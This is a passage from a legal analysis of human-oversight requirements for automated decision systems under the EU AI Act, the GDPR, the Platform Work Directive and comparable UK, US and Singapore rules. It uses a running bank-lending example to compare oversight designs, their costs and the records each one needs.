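Laux and Ruschemeier's study of automation bias in the Act focuses on the second ability in that list. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but does not require anyone to show that overseers resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this focus on the provider neglects causes in the system's design and the setting where it is used. For example, the software company can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides whether an officer reads 42 files a day or 400. They also consider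 the requirement hard to enforce and ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of awareness of it. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

The experiments described earlier support their view. A general warning did not stop professionals from discriminating, while accuracy ratings on individual cases improved physicians' scores. A provider could argue that either kind of warning meets the Act's requirement.

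A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, goes beyond awareness by suggesting a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff notice. In one example, a system that proposes payments to families in need suggests an amount that does not fit a family's income, and the official has to mark the error and enter the right amount. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because an error planted in live operation could become a real one.

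### Two people for one match

The fifth paragraph sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a station against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so a bank that compares a customer's selfie with their passport does not need two people to verify the match.

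"Separately" may be less demanding than it sounds. Recital 73 allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. Article 14 does not require the two people to use different evidence, or the second to decide without seeing the first's verdict. They may therefore accept many of the same false matches.

The requirement for a second person does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The rest of Article 14 still applies to these systems. A second check could hold up a long queue at a border or a police search for a missing child. But in these fields a false match can also lead to an arrest, as it did in Detroit, or to a deportation. Article 14 gives no criteria for when a second check is disproportionate.

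### Duties at other stages

Several other articles cover stages that Article 14 leaves out, or add to it during use.

| Stage | Article | Who acts | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, testing and later revisions | 9 | Provider | Identify risks, reduce them by design where feasible, test against thresholds set beforehand, and repeat throughout the life cycle |
| Real-world test before release | 60 | Provider, sometimes with a deployer | Get a plan approved and participants' consent; test for up to six months, extendable by six; have qualified people oversee the test and keep outputs reversible |
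| Before first use | 27 | Deployer | Assess the impact on fundamental rights, including how human oversight will work |
| Routine use | 26 | Deployer | Give overseers competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; suspend it and report if it presents a risk |
| Routine use and updates | 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime |
| After a serious incident | 73 | Provider | Report to the authorities, usually within 15 days |

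Article 27 applies only to some deployers, expressly including those that score people's creditworthiness, so the bank has to write the assessment. It also has to update the assessment if its oversight arrangements change.

It is harder to tell which rules apply to the bank's trial without effect. Article 60, as amended by the Omnibus, covers tests that take place before a system goes on the market. If the software company runs such a test with the bank, applicants have to consent. If self-employed applicants refuse more often than others, the test may include too few of them to reveal a fault that affects them. Article 60 no longer applies once the system is on sale. The bank might then let the system score applicants for two months without acting on the scores. It is unclear whether this already counts as using the system, which would mean the bank needs overseers under Article 26, but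 assigning them anyway would take little effort.

The Omnibus also lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in cars, aircraft and other products covered by their own safety laws. The EU's list of conditions for these tests omits Article 60's requirement that people be able to reverse the system's outputs, perhaps because some outputs, such as a braking manoeuvre, can't be reversed.

During routine use, a bank can fulfil the monitoring duty in Article 26 by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. Under the Omnibus, deployers may now process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect bias that is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must meet conditions on security, access and deletion, and show that other data would not be enough. Without such data, an analyst can compare refusal rates by type of employment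 but not by ethnic origin. The provision does not require deployers to run such checks.

The duty to report serious incidents might not cover the fault that makes the system wrongly refuse 100 self-employed applicants a month. A serious incident means death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. EU equality law does not generally protect people from discrimination for being self-employed. If most of the 100 were women or belonged to one ethnic group, the case for reporting would be much stronger. The bank should therefore set its own, lower threshold for investigating.

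None of these articles contains a specific duty for the retirement stage, when the bank has switched the system off but still holds loans it granted using its scores.

### What official guidance there is

The Act relies on technical standards to spell out its general requirements, and most of these standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, had been published and the rest were still in development.

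Commission guidelines could also help. The May 2026 draft covers which systems are high-risk, and Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that guidelines on the duties themselves are to follow. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and 26, which include the oversight duties, but sets no date for them. Even final guidelines would not settle every dispute, because such guidelines are non-binding and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the last word, as datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out about the May draft.

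For now, AESIA's guide is one of the few official documents that recommend one form of oversight over another. It usually recommends human-in-the-loop for high-risk systems where someone needs to validate each action, even when there are many. It describes human-on-the-loop as "not particularly recommended" because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. The deployer decides which form to use, and the provider supplies the technical means.

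AESIA defines human-on-the-loop as intervention after the system has acted, which is closer to later review, so its concern about irreversible effects does not obviously apply to an officer who can veto a decision before it takes effect. The guide also does not account for the cost of having a person approve every decision. At €20 a file, reviewing all 10,000 applications costs the bank €200,000 a month, while reviewing the 1,680 most doubtful ones costs €33,600.

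The duty in Article 14 has not yet taken effect, so no court can have applied it to a loan system. The following three designs can therefore only be compared with the article's text.

### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

Suppose two officers review the 1,680 applications that the routing rule selects, and the other 8,320 decisions take effect automatically. The best argument that this complies is that the Act requires two people to confirm every biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but has no such requirement for loans. Article 14 therefore presumably does not require a person to approve each loan decision. It requires that overseers be *able* to override or reverse an output, and an officer who can reopen any refusal can do that.

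Routing may even serve the article's aim better than having a person approve every application. If the same two officers had to approve all 10,000, they would have about 1.7 minutes for each. That would resemble the arrangement AESIA recommends, but it would be hard to call it effective oversight.

One could argue that the system does not comply, because the ability to override it does little good if nobody has a reason to do so. When the system wrongly refuses someone with 99.9% confidence, no officer sees the file, and the applicant may not know there is anything to complain about. Article 14 requires overseers to be able to override the system "in any particular situation", and a regulator could hold that this includes situations where the system is confident but wrong.

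The bank's position would be much stronger if it checked a random sample of automatic decisions, monitored results by group and gave applicants an easy way to request a review. Article 26 also obliges the bank, as a deployer, to follow the provider's instructions. If these require an officer to read every refusal, the bank cannot issue refusals that no officer has read, however good its statistics are. Data protection law may separately restrict automatic refusals.

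No authority has settled whether oversight may be commensurate with the risk of each case or only with the risk of the system as a whole. Article 14 refers to the risks of "the high-risk AI system", which favours the second reading. But it also refers to the context of use, which could support the first, since a small overdraft is arguably a different context from a mortgage.

### Monitoring with a stop button

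In a cheaper design, no officer reads any files. Instead, an analyst watches refusal rates and can halt the system within the hour. She therefore has two of the listed abilities, monitoring for anomalies and interrupting the system.

It is much less clear that she can override or reverse a particular output. If her dashboard shows only totals, she can stop all 10,000 decisions but has no way to correct an individual one. The bank could argue that "as appropriate and proportionate" excuses it from giving her that ability. This argument is weak for credit, because a wrong refusal harms an identifiable person whose file someone could reopen. Monitoring with a stop button is therefore probably not enough by itself, but it becomes more defensible if the bank adds officers who can correct individual decisions.

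The stop button must also halt the system "in a safe state". For a machine, this may mean it stops moving. But if the bank halts its loan system without enough officers to take over, thousands of applicants are left waiting. AESIA's guide calls for a way to deactivate the system immediately, whichever form of oversight the deployer chooses, and refers to a business continuity plan for restoring the process. The Act also leaves open whether a stop button satisfies Article 14 if the bank has no such plan.

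### Oversight that loosens over time

In the third design, officers approve every output at first. Once blind checks find no errors in 750 files of one loan type, the bank lets the system decide loans of that type automatically and relies on monitoring and sampling.

The Act gives some support for easing oversight over time. Article 9 treats risk management as a process that continues through the whole life cycle, and Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting evidence of performance. If the evidence shows that the risk is lower than the provider first expected, oversight measures commensurate with that risk could also be lighter.

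But Article 14 also ties oversight to the system's level of autonomy. When the bank stops approving outputs, the system becomes more autonomous, which is a reason for stronger measures, although the bank wants weaker ones. The bank's best response is to replace the approvals with another measure, such as monitoring by group that the analyst has already shown to work.

Timing is also a difficulty, because the provider must identify oversight measures before it puts the system on the market. If the bank loosens oversight in its second year to an arrangement the provider did not identify, it may be departing from the instructions. A provider could avoid this by describing the whole sequence of oversight arrangements from the start, including the evidence needed for each step and the conditions for returning to closer oversight.

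For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 of the Act already contains a provision similar to the FDA's change control plans. Changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 concerns changes to the system and its performance, so applying the same reasoning to changes in oversight is an analogy that no authority is known to have confirmed.

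If the bank goes ahead without the provider, it risks breaching the instructions and also becoming the system's provider itself. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Rewriting the software so that it sends out refusals without approval might count as a substantial modification, though a change in staffing alone probably would not. The Omnibus softens the consequences by requiring the original provider to give the new one documentation, technical access and information about known failures.

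### Too heavy or too weak

The EU's legislators have accepted part of the complaint that the Act is too burdensome. In the Omnibus's preamble, they acknowledge that compliance has been harder than expected and attribute this to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The Omnibus also weakened the general duty to train staff, so that providers and deployers now have to support their employees' AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. It did not change Article 14 or the requirement in Article 26 that overseers have the necessary training.

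The bank's burden comes largely from not knowing which oversight design is enough. AESIA's advice and the routing plan differ in cost by about €166,000 a month, and breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A cautious bank may therefore pay for approvals that prevent few errors, because they are the easiest form of oversight to show a regulator.

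Other critics want stronger rules or firmer enforcement. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups are urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. Green objects that earlier oversight policies rely on people to catch errors without evidence that people can do so, and this objection also applies to Article 14. The article lists what overseers must be able to do but sets no minimum share of wrong outputs they must catch. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against thresholds set in advance, but neither article expressly extends this testing to the people who oversee the system. The Commission could close much of that gap by accepting measurements of overseers' performance, in its guidelines, as evidence that oversight is effective.

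## How other laws combine human checks

The bank already has a legal duty to involve people in its loan decisions, before the AI Act's oversight rules apply in December 2027. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, which concerns whether people can oversee a system, Article 22 concerns how a single decision was made.

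### A person in the decision, or a person on request

The EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit-scoring case, that Article 22 works as a general prohibition, although it is worded as a right. It therefore protects applicants who have never heard of it. It has three exceptions: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant give her side, contest the decision and have a person intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards.

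Under Article 22, the bank can have an officer decide each application with the score as one piece of evidence, or let the system decide under an exception and offer a human review to anyone who asks. It does not have to do both. The bank may find the contract exception hard to use because twelve officers could do the work by hand, so automation is arguably convenient but not necessary.

This creates an incentive to choose the weaker check. If a bank officer signs every file after one minute, the checks cost €20,000 a month at the earlier rate of €20 for ten minutes. If the system decides instead, and 5% of the 4,000 refused applicants ask for a half-hour review, the reviews cost €12,000 and 200 people get a proper look at their case. But if a one-minute signature were enough to make a decision no longer "solely" automated, Article 22 would not apply, so the bank would have lighter duties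 and refused applicants would lose their right under it to a real reviewer.

EU data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines adopted in 2018. Under these, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The one-minute officer would almost certainly fail this test, because she has no time to consider the data. It is harder to say whether four minutes would be enough, because the guidelines set no minimum time per file.

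Baum and Laux note that lawyers commonly read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. A required signature puts a human in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, even if signing is routine, but the signed decisions can still count as solely automated under the guidelines. "In the loop" is therefore a poor shorthand for complying with Article 22.

The article may also change. A proposal in the EU's wider Digital Omnibus, a package that also amends privacy law, would have weakened it. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the proposal, though the draft could still change.

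### When the score is the decision

The Court's 2023 judgment made nominal review riskier. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some of the data. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

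The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. The judges worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

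After this judgment, a process can be unlawful even with a person at the end of it, because what matters is how much the result depends on the score. The Court did not say how much dependence is too much. If the bank's officers refuse 98% of applicants with low scores, they appear to draw strongly on the score, but if they refuse 70%, this is much less clear.

The agreement rate is an awkward measure of human review, because careful officers also agree with a system that is usually right. If 95% of its outputs are right, officers who review perfectly will agree with it 95% of the time, only five points less than officers who accept every output. A court that looked only at how often officers follow the score would find it hard to tell careful review from rubber-stamping.

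Under the judgment, whether SCHUFA is making automated decisions depends partly on how closely loan officers at other companies follow its scores, which SCHUFA cannot observe directly. Companies that sell scores could require their customers by contract to review files properly and report how often they depart from the score.

The bank in the running example is in a different position because it runs the software itself. It both produces the score and makes the decision, so it cannot shift responsibility to another company and can be asked to explain the result. It is uncertain how far the judgment applies to such a bank, though the Court's broad reading of "decision" suggests that it might. If the software company calculated scores on its own account and sold them to twenty banks, its position would be much closer to SCHUFA's.

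### The fine against Uber

In the largest recent case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about those decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Uber has stopped these practices and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

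Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". Verdier was thus describing approval before a decision takes effect, not a right to complain afterwards. A driver whose complaint succeeds still loses income while the account is deactivated.

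This kind of protection can also be slow. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022, but the fine came only in August 2026. Article 22 would not have required Uber to check every year or two whether its deactivations were fair.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since required such checks in *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It covers companies, such as delivery and ride-hailing services, that use automated systems to organise work through an app or website. Most of its rules on algorithms protect both employees and the self-employed.

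The most important difference from Article 22 is in the trigger. The directive covers decisions that automated systems "take or support", so a platform cannot escape it by adding someone who clicks "confirm". The duties then grow with the seriousness of the decision:

| Decision | What the platform owes the worker |
|---|---|
| Any significant decision an automated system takes or supports, such as who gets which deliveries | An explanation, a contact person with the authority to discuss it, and a review on request |
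| Refusing payment or changing someone's contractual status | The same, plus written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect |
| Restricting, suspending or closing an account, or anything equally harmful | All of these, and a human being must take the decision |

An algorithm can therefore still assign deliveries by itself, which it has to do within seconds, but it cannot suspend a courier. The directive makes no exception for urgent cases, so if a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, the platform needs someone on duty to block the driver's account.

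Suppose a platform's fraud detector flags a courier and an employee suspends his account on 1 March. The courier gets written reasons that day and asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has two weeks from his request to answer, until 24 March. But if the suspension violated his rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the decision, by 15 March. If the platform waits until 24 March to reply, it can miss the correction deadline by nine days. If it cannot undo the decision, it must offer compensation.

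The directive's review procedure excludes people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, a group that can include some self-employed people. A human must still decide whether to suspend them, but they cannot use the procedure to challenge the decision.

Beyond single cases, a platform must continuously oversee its systems and, at least every two years, evaluate the effects of their decisions, including on equal treatment. Workers' representatives take part in the evaluation and receive information on it. If the platform finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of someone's rights, it must act to prevent a repeat, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

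An Italian case shows why this second layer is useful. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna against the delivery company Deliveroo. Deliveroo's system reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. Someone reviewing one rider's record might have found that the system had applied its rule correctly. An evaluation comparing riders who had been ill or on strike with other riders could have revealed that the rule itself was at fault.

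However, a fault that appears just after one evaluation could last two years, until the next. If it wrongly blocked 20 couriers a month, it could affect 480 in that time. The general oversight that the directive requires should catch the fault sooner, but the directive does not specify how often anyone has to check the system.

### Who the human is

The European Union's directive covers overseers in more detail than most laws do. It requires platforms to have enough overseers, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It also protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this job, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not. This protection matters because, in discussions after the hiring and lending experiment described earlier, professionals were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines. It removes one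 reason to keep quiet, but it does not help an overseer who fails to notice an error.

These requirements apply to the people who oversee and evaluate the system, but the clause that reserves suspensions for a "human being" sets no standard of competence for that person. A platform could have one employee confirm 400 suspensions a day and argue that a human decided each one. The duty to give written reasons makes that argument somewhat harder to defend, but software can write the reasons too. GDPR authorities enforce these provisions where data protection is concerned, and they could apply their test of meaningful involvement here. They can impose fines up to the GDPR's highest limit.

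Some evidence suggests that reviews matter in this field. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. This high rate of reversal supports having a person review each case before the account is deactivated. It does not prove that the reviewer would have decided more of these cases correctly, especially if she saw only the fraud score and a confirm button.

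The directive also sets duties before a system is in use. The platform must assess the risks to personal data and ask workers for their views. It must consult workers' representatives before it introduces a system or changes one substantially. In a country where it has more than 250 workers, it must also pay for an expert to advise the representatives, as long as the cost is proportionate. The directive bans outright the use of these systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether workers will exercise rights such as joining a union. Because lawmakers set these limits, neither the platform nor its overseers can relax them, even if a system performs well.

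### Most countries missed the deadline

All this depends on national law, because a directive instructs member states to legislate and a courier generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. The deadline for adopting those laws was 2 December 2026. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted them. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had already said France would be late.

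Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that all but four states missed the deadline. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in the keywords of *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. On deadline day, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The Commission can also take late countries to court. Germany, for example, had to pay €34 million for its delay in implementing the EU's rules on whistle-blowers (Simet and Bacciarelli).

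In the other 23 countries, a courier who suddenly loses their account can still rely on Article 22, which applies throughout the EU without national legislation, and on any protection national law already provided. The EU's most detailed combination of human checks is still mostly unimplemented, and nobody has data on whether it works.

### Britain, California, Washington and Singapore

The UK inherited Article 22 and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and when judging this, organisations must consider how far profiling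 produced the result. A British bank therefore has less reason to employ nominal reviewers, because it can usually automate the decision openly and assign staff to the cases people contest.

California's privacy regulator has a more concrete test for human involvement. Under the regulations it finalised in 2025, a human is involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that meets this test falls outside the rules on automated decision-making technology. Otherwise, it must notify people and let them opt out, though it can often replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human reviewer. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations matter less for banks than for landlords and employers, because the underlying state law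 exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers.

The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, sets much broader duties for the US government's own systems. It covers "high-impact" AI, roughly meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to things such as credit. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. If a federal agency used the loan system for small-business loans, neither an attentive officer nor good test results would be enough on their own to comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing, and the memorandum does not specify whether oversight means approving each loan.

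Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents is voluntary. Besides the approval checkpoints described earlier, it recommends technical controls, monitoring after release, and limits on what an agent may access and do. It suits long tasks better than Article 22 does, because an agent may take 300 small steps before anything that looks like a decision about a person.

### Prescribed, permitted or ignored

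The Platform Work Directive and the American memorandum require combinations of human checks, and Singapore recommends one. The UK Act and Article 22 permit combinations but do not require them. Article 22 and California's test of human involvement apply mainly to the final decision, although the SCHUFA judgment extends Article 22 to the earlier score when the decision depends on it.

| Rule | Trigger | Compulsory human role | Second layer | Varies with risk or stage |
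|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Real involvement, or intervention on request under the contract and consent exceptions | No | Little; stricter for sensitive data |
| Platform Work Directive | Significant decision about a worker that a system takes or supports | A human decides on suspensions; most workers can request a review | Yes, an evaluation at least every two years | Yes, both |
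| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervention on request | No | Stricter for sensitive data |
| California's regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | None if people can opt out; an appeal can often replace the opt-out | A risk assessment, but no second reviewer | Limited to significant decisions |
| US federal memorandum | AI as a principal basis for high-impact decisions | Suitable oversight, and an appeal | Yes, testing and monitoring | Yes, both |
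| Singapore's agent framework | Use of AI agents | None; it recommends approval at checkpoints | Recommended | Yes, both |

These differences affect the bank's plan to have officers read only the doubtful applications. A British bank could probably do this with the statutory safeguards in place. In the EU, the bank needs an exception to Article 22 for the automatic decisions, and relying on one for refusals carries considerable legal risk.

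The bank could reduce the risk by automating only approvals and sending every proposed refusal to an officer. An automatic approval also has legal effects, so the bank would still need an exception, but few people will challenge a loan they asked for. Reading 4,000 refusals a month at ten minutes each takes about 667 hours, which is the work of nearly five officers and costs €80,000.

That would comply with Article 22 more clearly than the original plan does, but it would protect applicants less than its cost suggests. Officers would read the files of all 100 wrongly refused self-employed applicants, but if they share the system's distrust of irregular income, they would confirm most of those refusals after considering each one. Article 22 does not require anyone to compare refusal rates, which would reveal the fault.

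## What an organisation would have to document

If a court asks the bank to show that its officers really considered each refusal, a policy telling them to do so is weak evidence, and so is a list of 4,000 signatures. The bank needs three kinds of record:

- A *design file* explains how oversight is meant to work and why, for example why officers read every mortgage application but only some overdraft applications.
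- An *operating file* holds the officers' manual, their training records, the rota and the list of people who may override a score.
- A *case log* records what happened to each application.

Each of these documents can look fine while the oversight fails. Suppose the design file allows ten minutes per case, but the rota gives one officer 1,680 cases a month. If she works 140 hours, she has five minutes for each. The design is sensible and the case log may show a decision on every case, so the problem appears only when someone compares the design file with the rota.

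### What the AI Act requires

Article 11 of the AI Act obliges the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The minimum contents, listed in Annex IV, include the main design choices and the reasons for them, signed and dated test reports, an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, later changes to the system, and a plan for monitoring it after release. This amounts to a design file, but it covers the provider's decisions. The software company can explain why it recommends that a human read refused mortgage applications, but not why the bank chose a particular cut-off for sending files to officers.

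Under Article 13, the provider also writes instructions for use. These cover the system's accuracy and known limits, the oversight measures, help with interpreting outputs and, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 26 requires the bank to assign trained overseers. It does not expressly require a rota or a training record, but a bank without them would struggle to prove that it had complied.

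Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by the German technology association VDE, lists three purposes for these logs: detecting risks and significant modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after release, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must identify the people who verified a match. It does not expressly require a loan system's log to name the officer who reviewed a file.

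Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period. Banks keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, so they may well have to keep them longer.

The provider has to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. If a deployer kept its logs for only six months, it could still find out two years later how oversight was supposed to work, but not what its overseers did. Six months is too short for lending, where someone who got a loan in January 2028 because of a misread income may not default until 2029. If the software company hosts the system, the bank's contract should guarantee it a copy of the logs.

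### What an adaptive design needs as well

These records would be nearly enough if oversight never changed. But the bank's routing changes over time, so two identical applications can be treated differently. To explain why, the bank has to record more than the Act expressly requires.

Suppose a woman who has recently changed jobs applies for a €12,000 loan. The system reads her monthly income as €340 instead of €3,400 and proposes a refusal. A useful record of her case might look like this:

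| Entry | Application of 14 March 2028 |
|---|---|
| System | Model version 3.2 |
| Risk tier | Tier 2 of 3, consumer loans above €5,000; reasons in the design file of 10 January |
| Routing rule | Version 5, in force since 1 March: officers read files with an expected saving of at least €70 |
| Why an officer reviewed it | Expected saving of €100; not part of the random sample |
| What she saw | Payslip and bank statements from 10:02; score hidden until 10:09 |
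| What she could do | Approve, refuse or ask for documents; no decision could go out until she released it |
| What she did | Judged the loan affordable at 10:08, saw the proposed refusal at 10:09, overrode it at 10:12; reason: "income misread" |
| Escalation | Reported the misreading to the risk analyst at 10:13; the analyst replied on 15 March |

If nobody reviews an application, the software can still record the first three entries and add "expected saving €10, not sampled". Without that line, the bank cannot tell whether the rule excluded the application from review or it was lost when the queue crashed.

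The version number of the routing rule matters because cut-offs change. Suppose one officer takes leave in August and the bank raises the cut-off from €70 to €90 for the month. The system refuses an applicant whose file has an expected saving of €80, and he complains in November, when the cut-off is back at €70. If the bank has stored only the current rule, whoever handles the complaint will wrongly conclude that an officer read his file.

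Raising the cut-off in August also loosened oversight, even if it looked like a staffing matter. Each loosening needs its own entry, stating the evidence for it, who proposed it, who approved it and what result would lead the bank to reverse it. When the bank stops approving small consumer loans by hand, for example, the entry might cite 750 blind checks without an error and name the risk committee as approver. The head of lending should not approve the change, because it lowers their costs. When a change tightens oversight, the bank can let the risk analyst make it immediately and write down her reasons the next day.

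### Filling in one layer of a template

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for the design file. Its opening part describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The organisation chooses the oversight layers that concern it and those it is responsible for. For each layer, it then describes the oversight task, technology, personnel and organisation, followed by a four-step process: monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. The detailed prompts are examples that users can drop or change.

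Here is the real-time layer for the loan system in routine use:

| Component | Entry for the bank's real-time layer |
|---|---|
| Oversight task | Correct wrong scores and leave right ones alone. Main risk: officers come to share the system's distrust of irregular income |
| Technology | A queue that selects files, and a screen with original documents that hides the score until the officer has recorded her own view. Fails if error estimates are out of date or documents are missing |
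| Personnel | Two loan officers who regularly decide loans without a score. They may override any score, but may not change the routing rule or halt the system |
| Organisation | 280 hours a month at ten minutes a file. Officers report to the head of risk |
| Monitor | Every mortgage file, other files above the cut-off, and 300 random files a month |
| Assess risk | Work out what the applicant can repay, then compare the result with the score |
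| Decide | Written affordability criteria, with room for judgement when income is irregular. A reason for every disagreement |
| Intervene | Override the score or hold the decision; reopen a wrong automatic decision; report every misread income the same day |

Filling this in shows that the bank's plan needs more officer hours than are available. The 1,680 routed files already fill the officers' 280 hours, and the 300 random files need another 50. The bank has to either find more staff or route only 1,380 files, which is why the loan record uses a cut-off of €70 instead of the earlier €60.

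The template has no field for threshold versions or for who approved a change. It has a prompt for recording the reasons for decisions, but in the hiring example the entry is only an instruction to document by reporting to the other layers. If a hiring manager reports by phone, no record remains. The bank can fix this by dating each completed template, keeping the old ones and attaching the entries for each change. It is also too early to say how well the template works in ordinary organisations, because Gaube and colleagues' own team filled in all four test cases.

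### Standards that are still drafts

The Act's delayed technical standards, known as harmonised standards, should add detail to these duties. If a provider follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research, they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025.

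Four documents matter most for oversight records. None was final at the latest stage shown here.

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage | What anyone can read free of charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | Contents, scope and some definitions |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight under the AI Act | Enquiry draft, August 2026 | Table of contents |
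| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, international | Final draft, by June 2026 | Opening clauses of the 2025 draft |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight, international | Draft ballot from November 2025 | Scope |

The oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, is the most relevant to the bank. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists three categories of measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Other headings cover reaction times, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, overload, and the review of oversight assignments. Another, "Testing for automation bias", could take the standard further than Article 14, which requires awareness of that bias. Approval of every output is not among the three categories, though a heading on biometric identification refers to preventing unreviewed outputs. Its absence from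 the categories is a weak hint that the standard will not treat approval as the normal form of oversight, but headings do not show what a clause requires.

DIN, the German standards body, sells the full draft from €105.20 and took comments until 7 October 2026. BSI, its British counterpart, also invited people to read and comment on the draft through its consultation page for the *AI trustworthiness framework*.

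CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a heading that calls for "continual reassessment" of which events to log. Its only heading on people involved in review concerns biometric identification, as in Article 12. A loan system that follows this standard might therefore still produce logs that do not name the reviewing officer.

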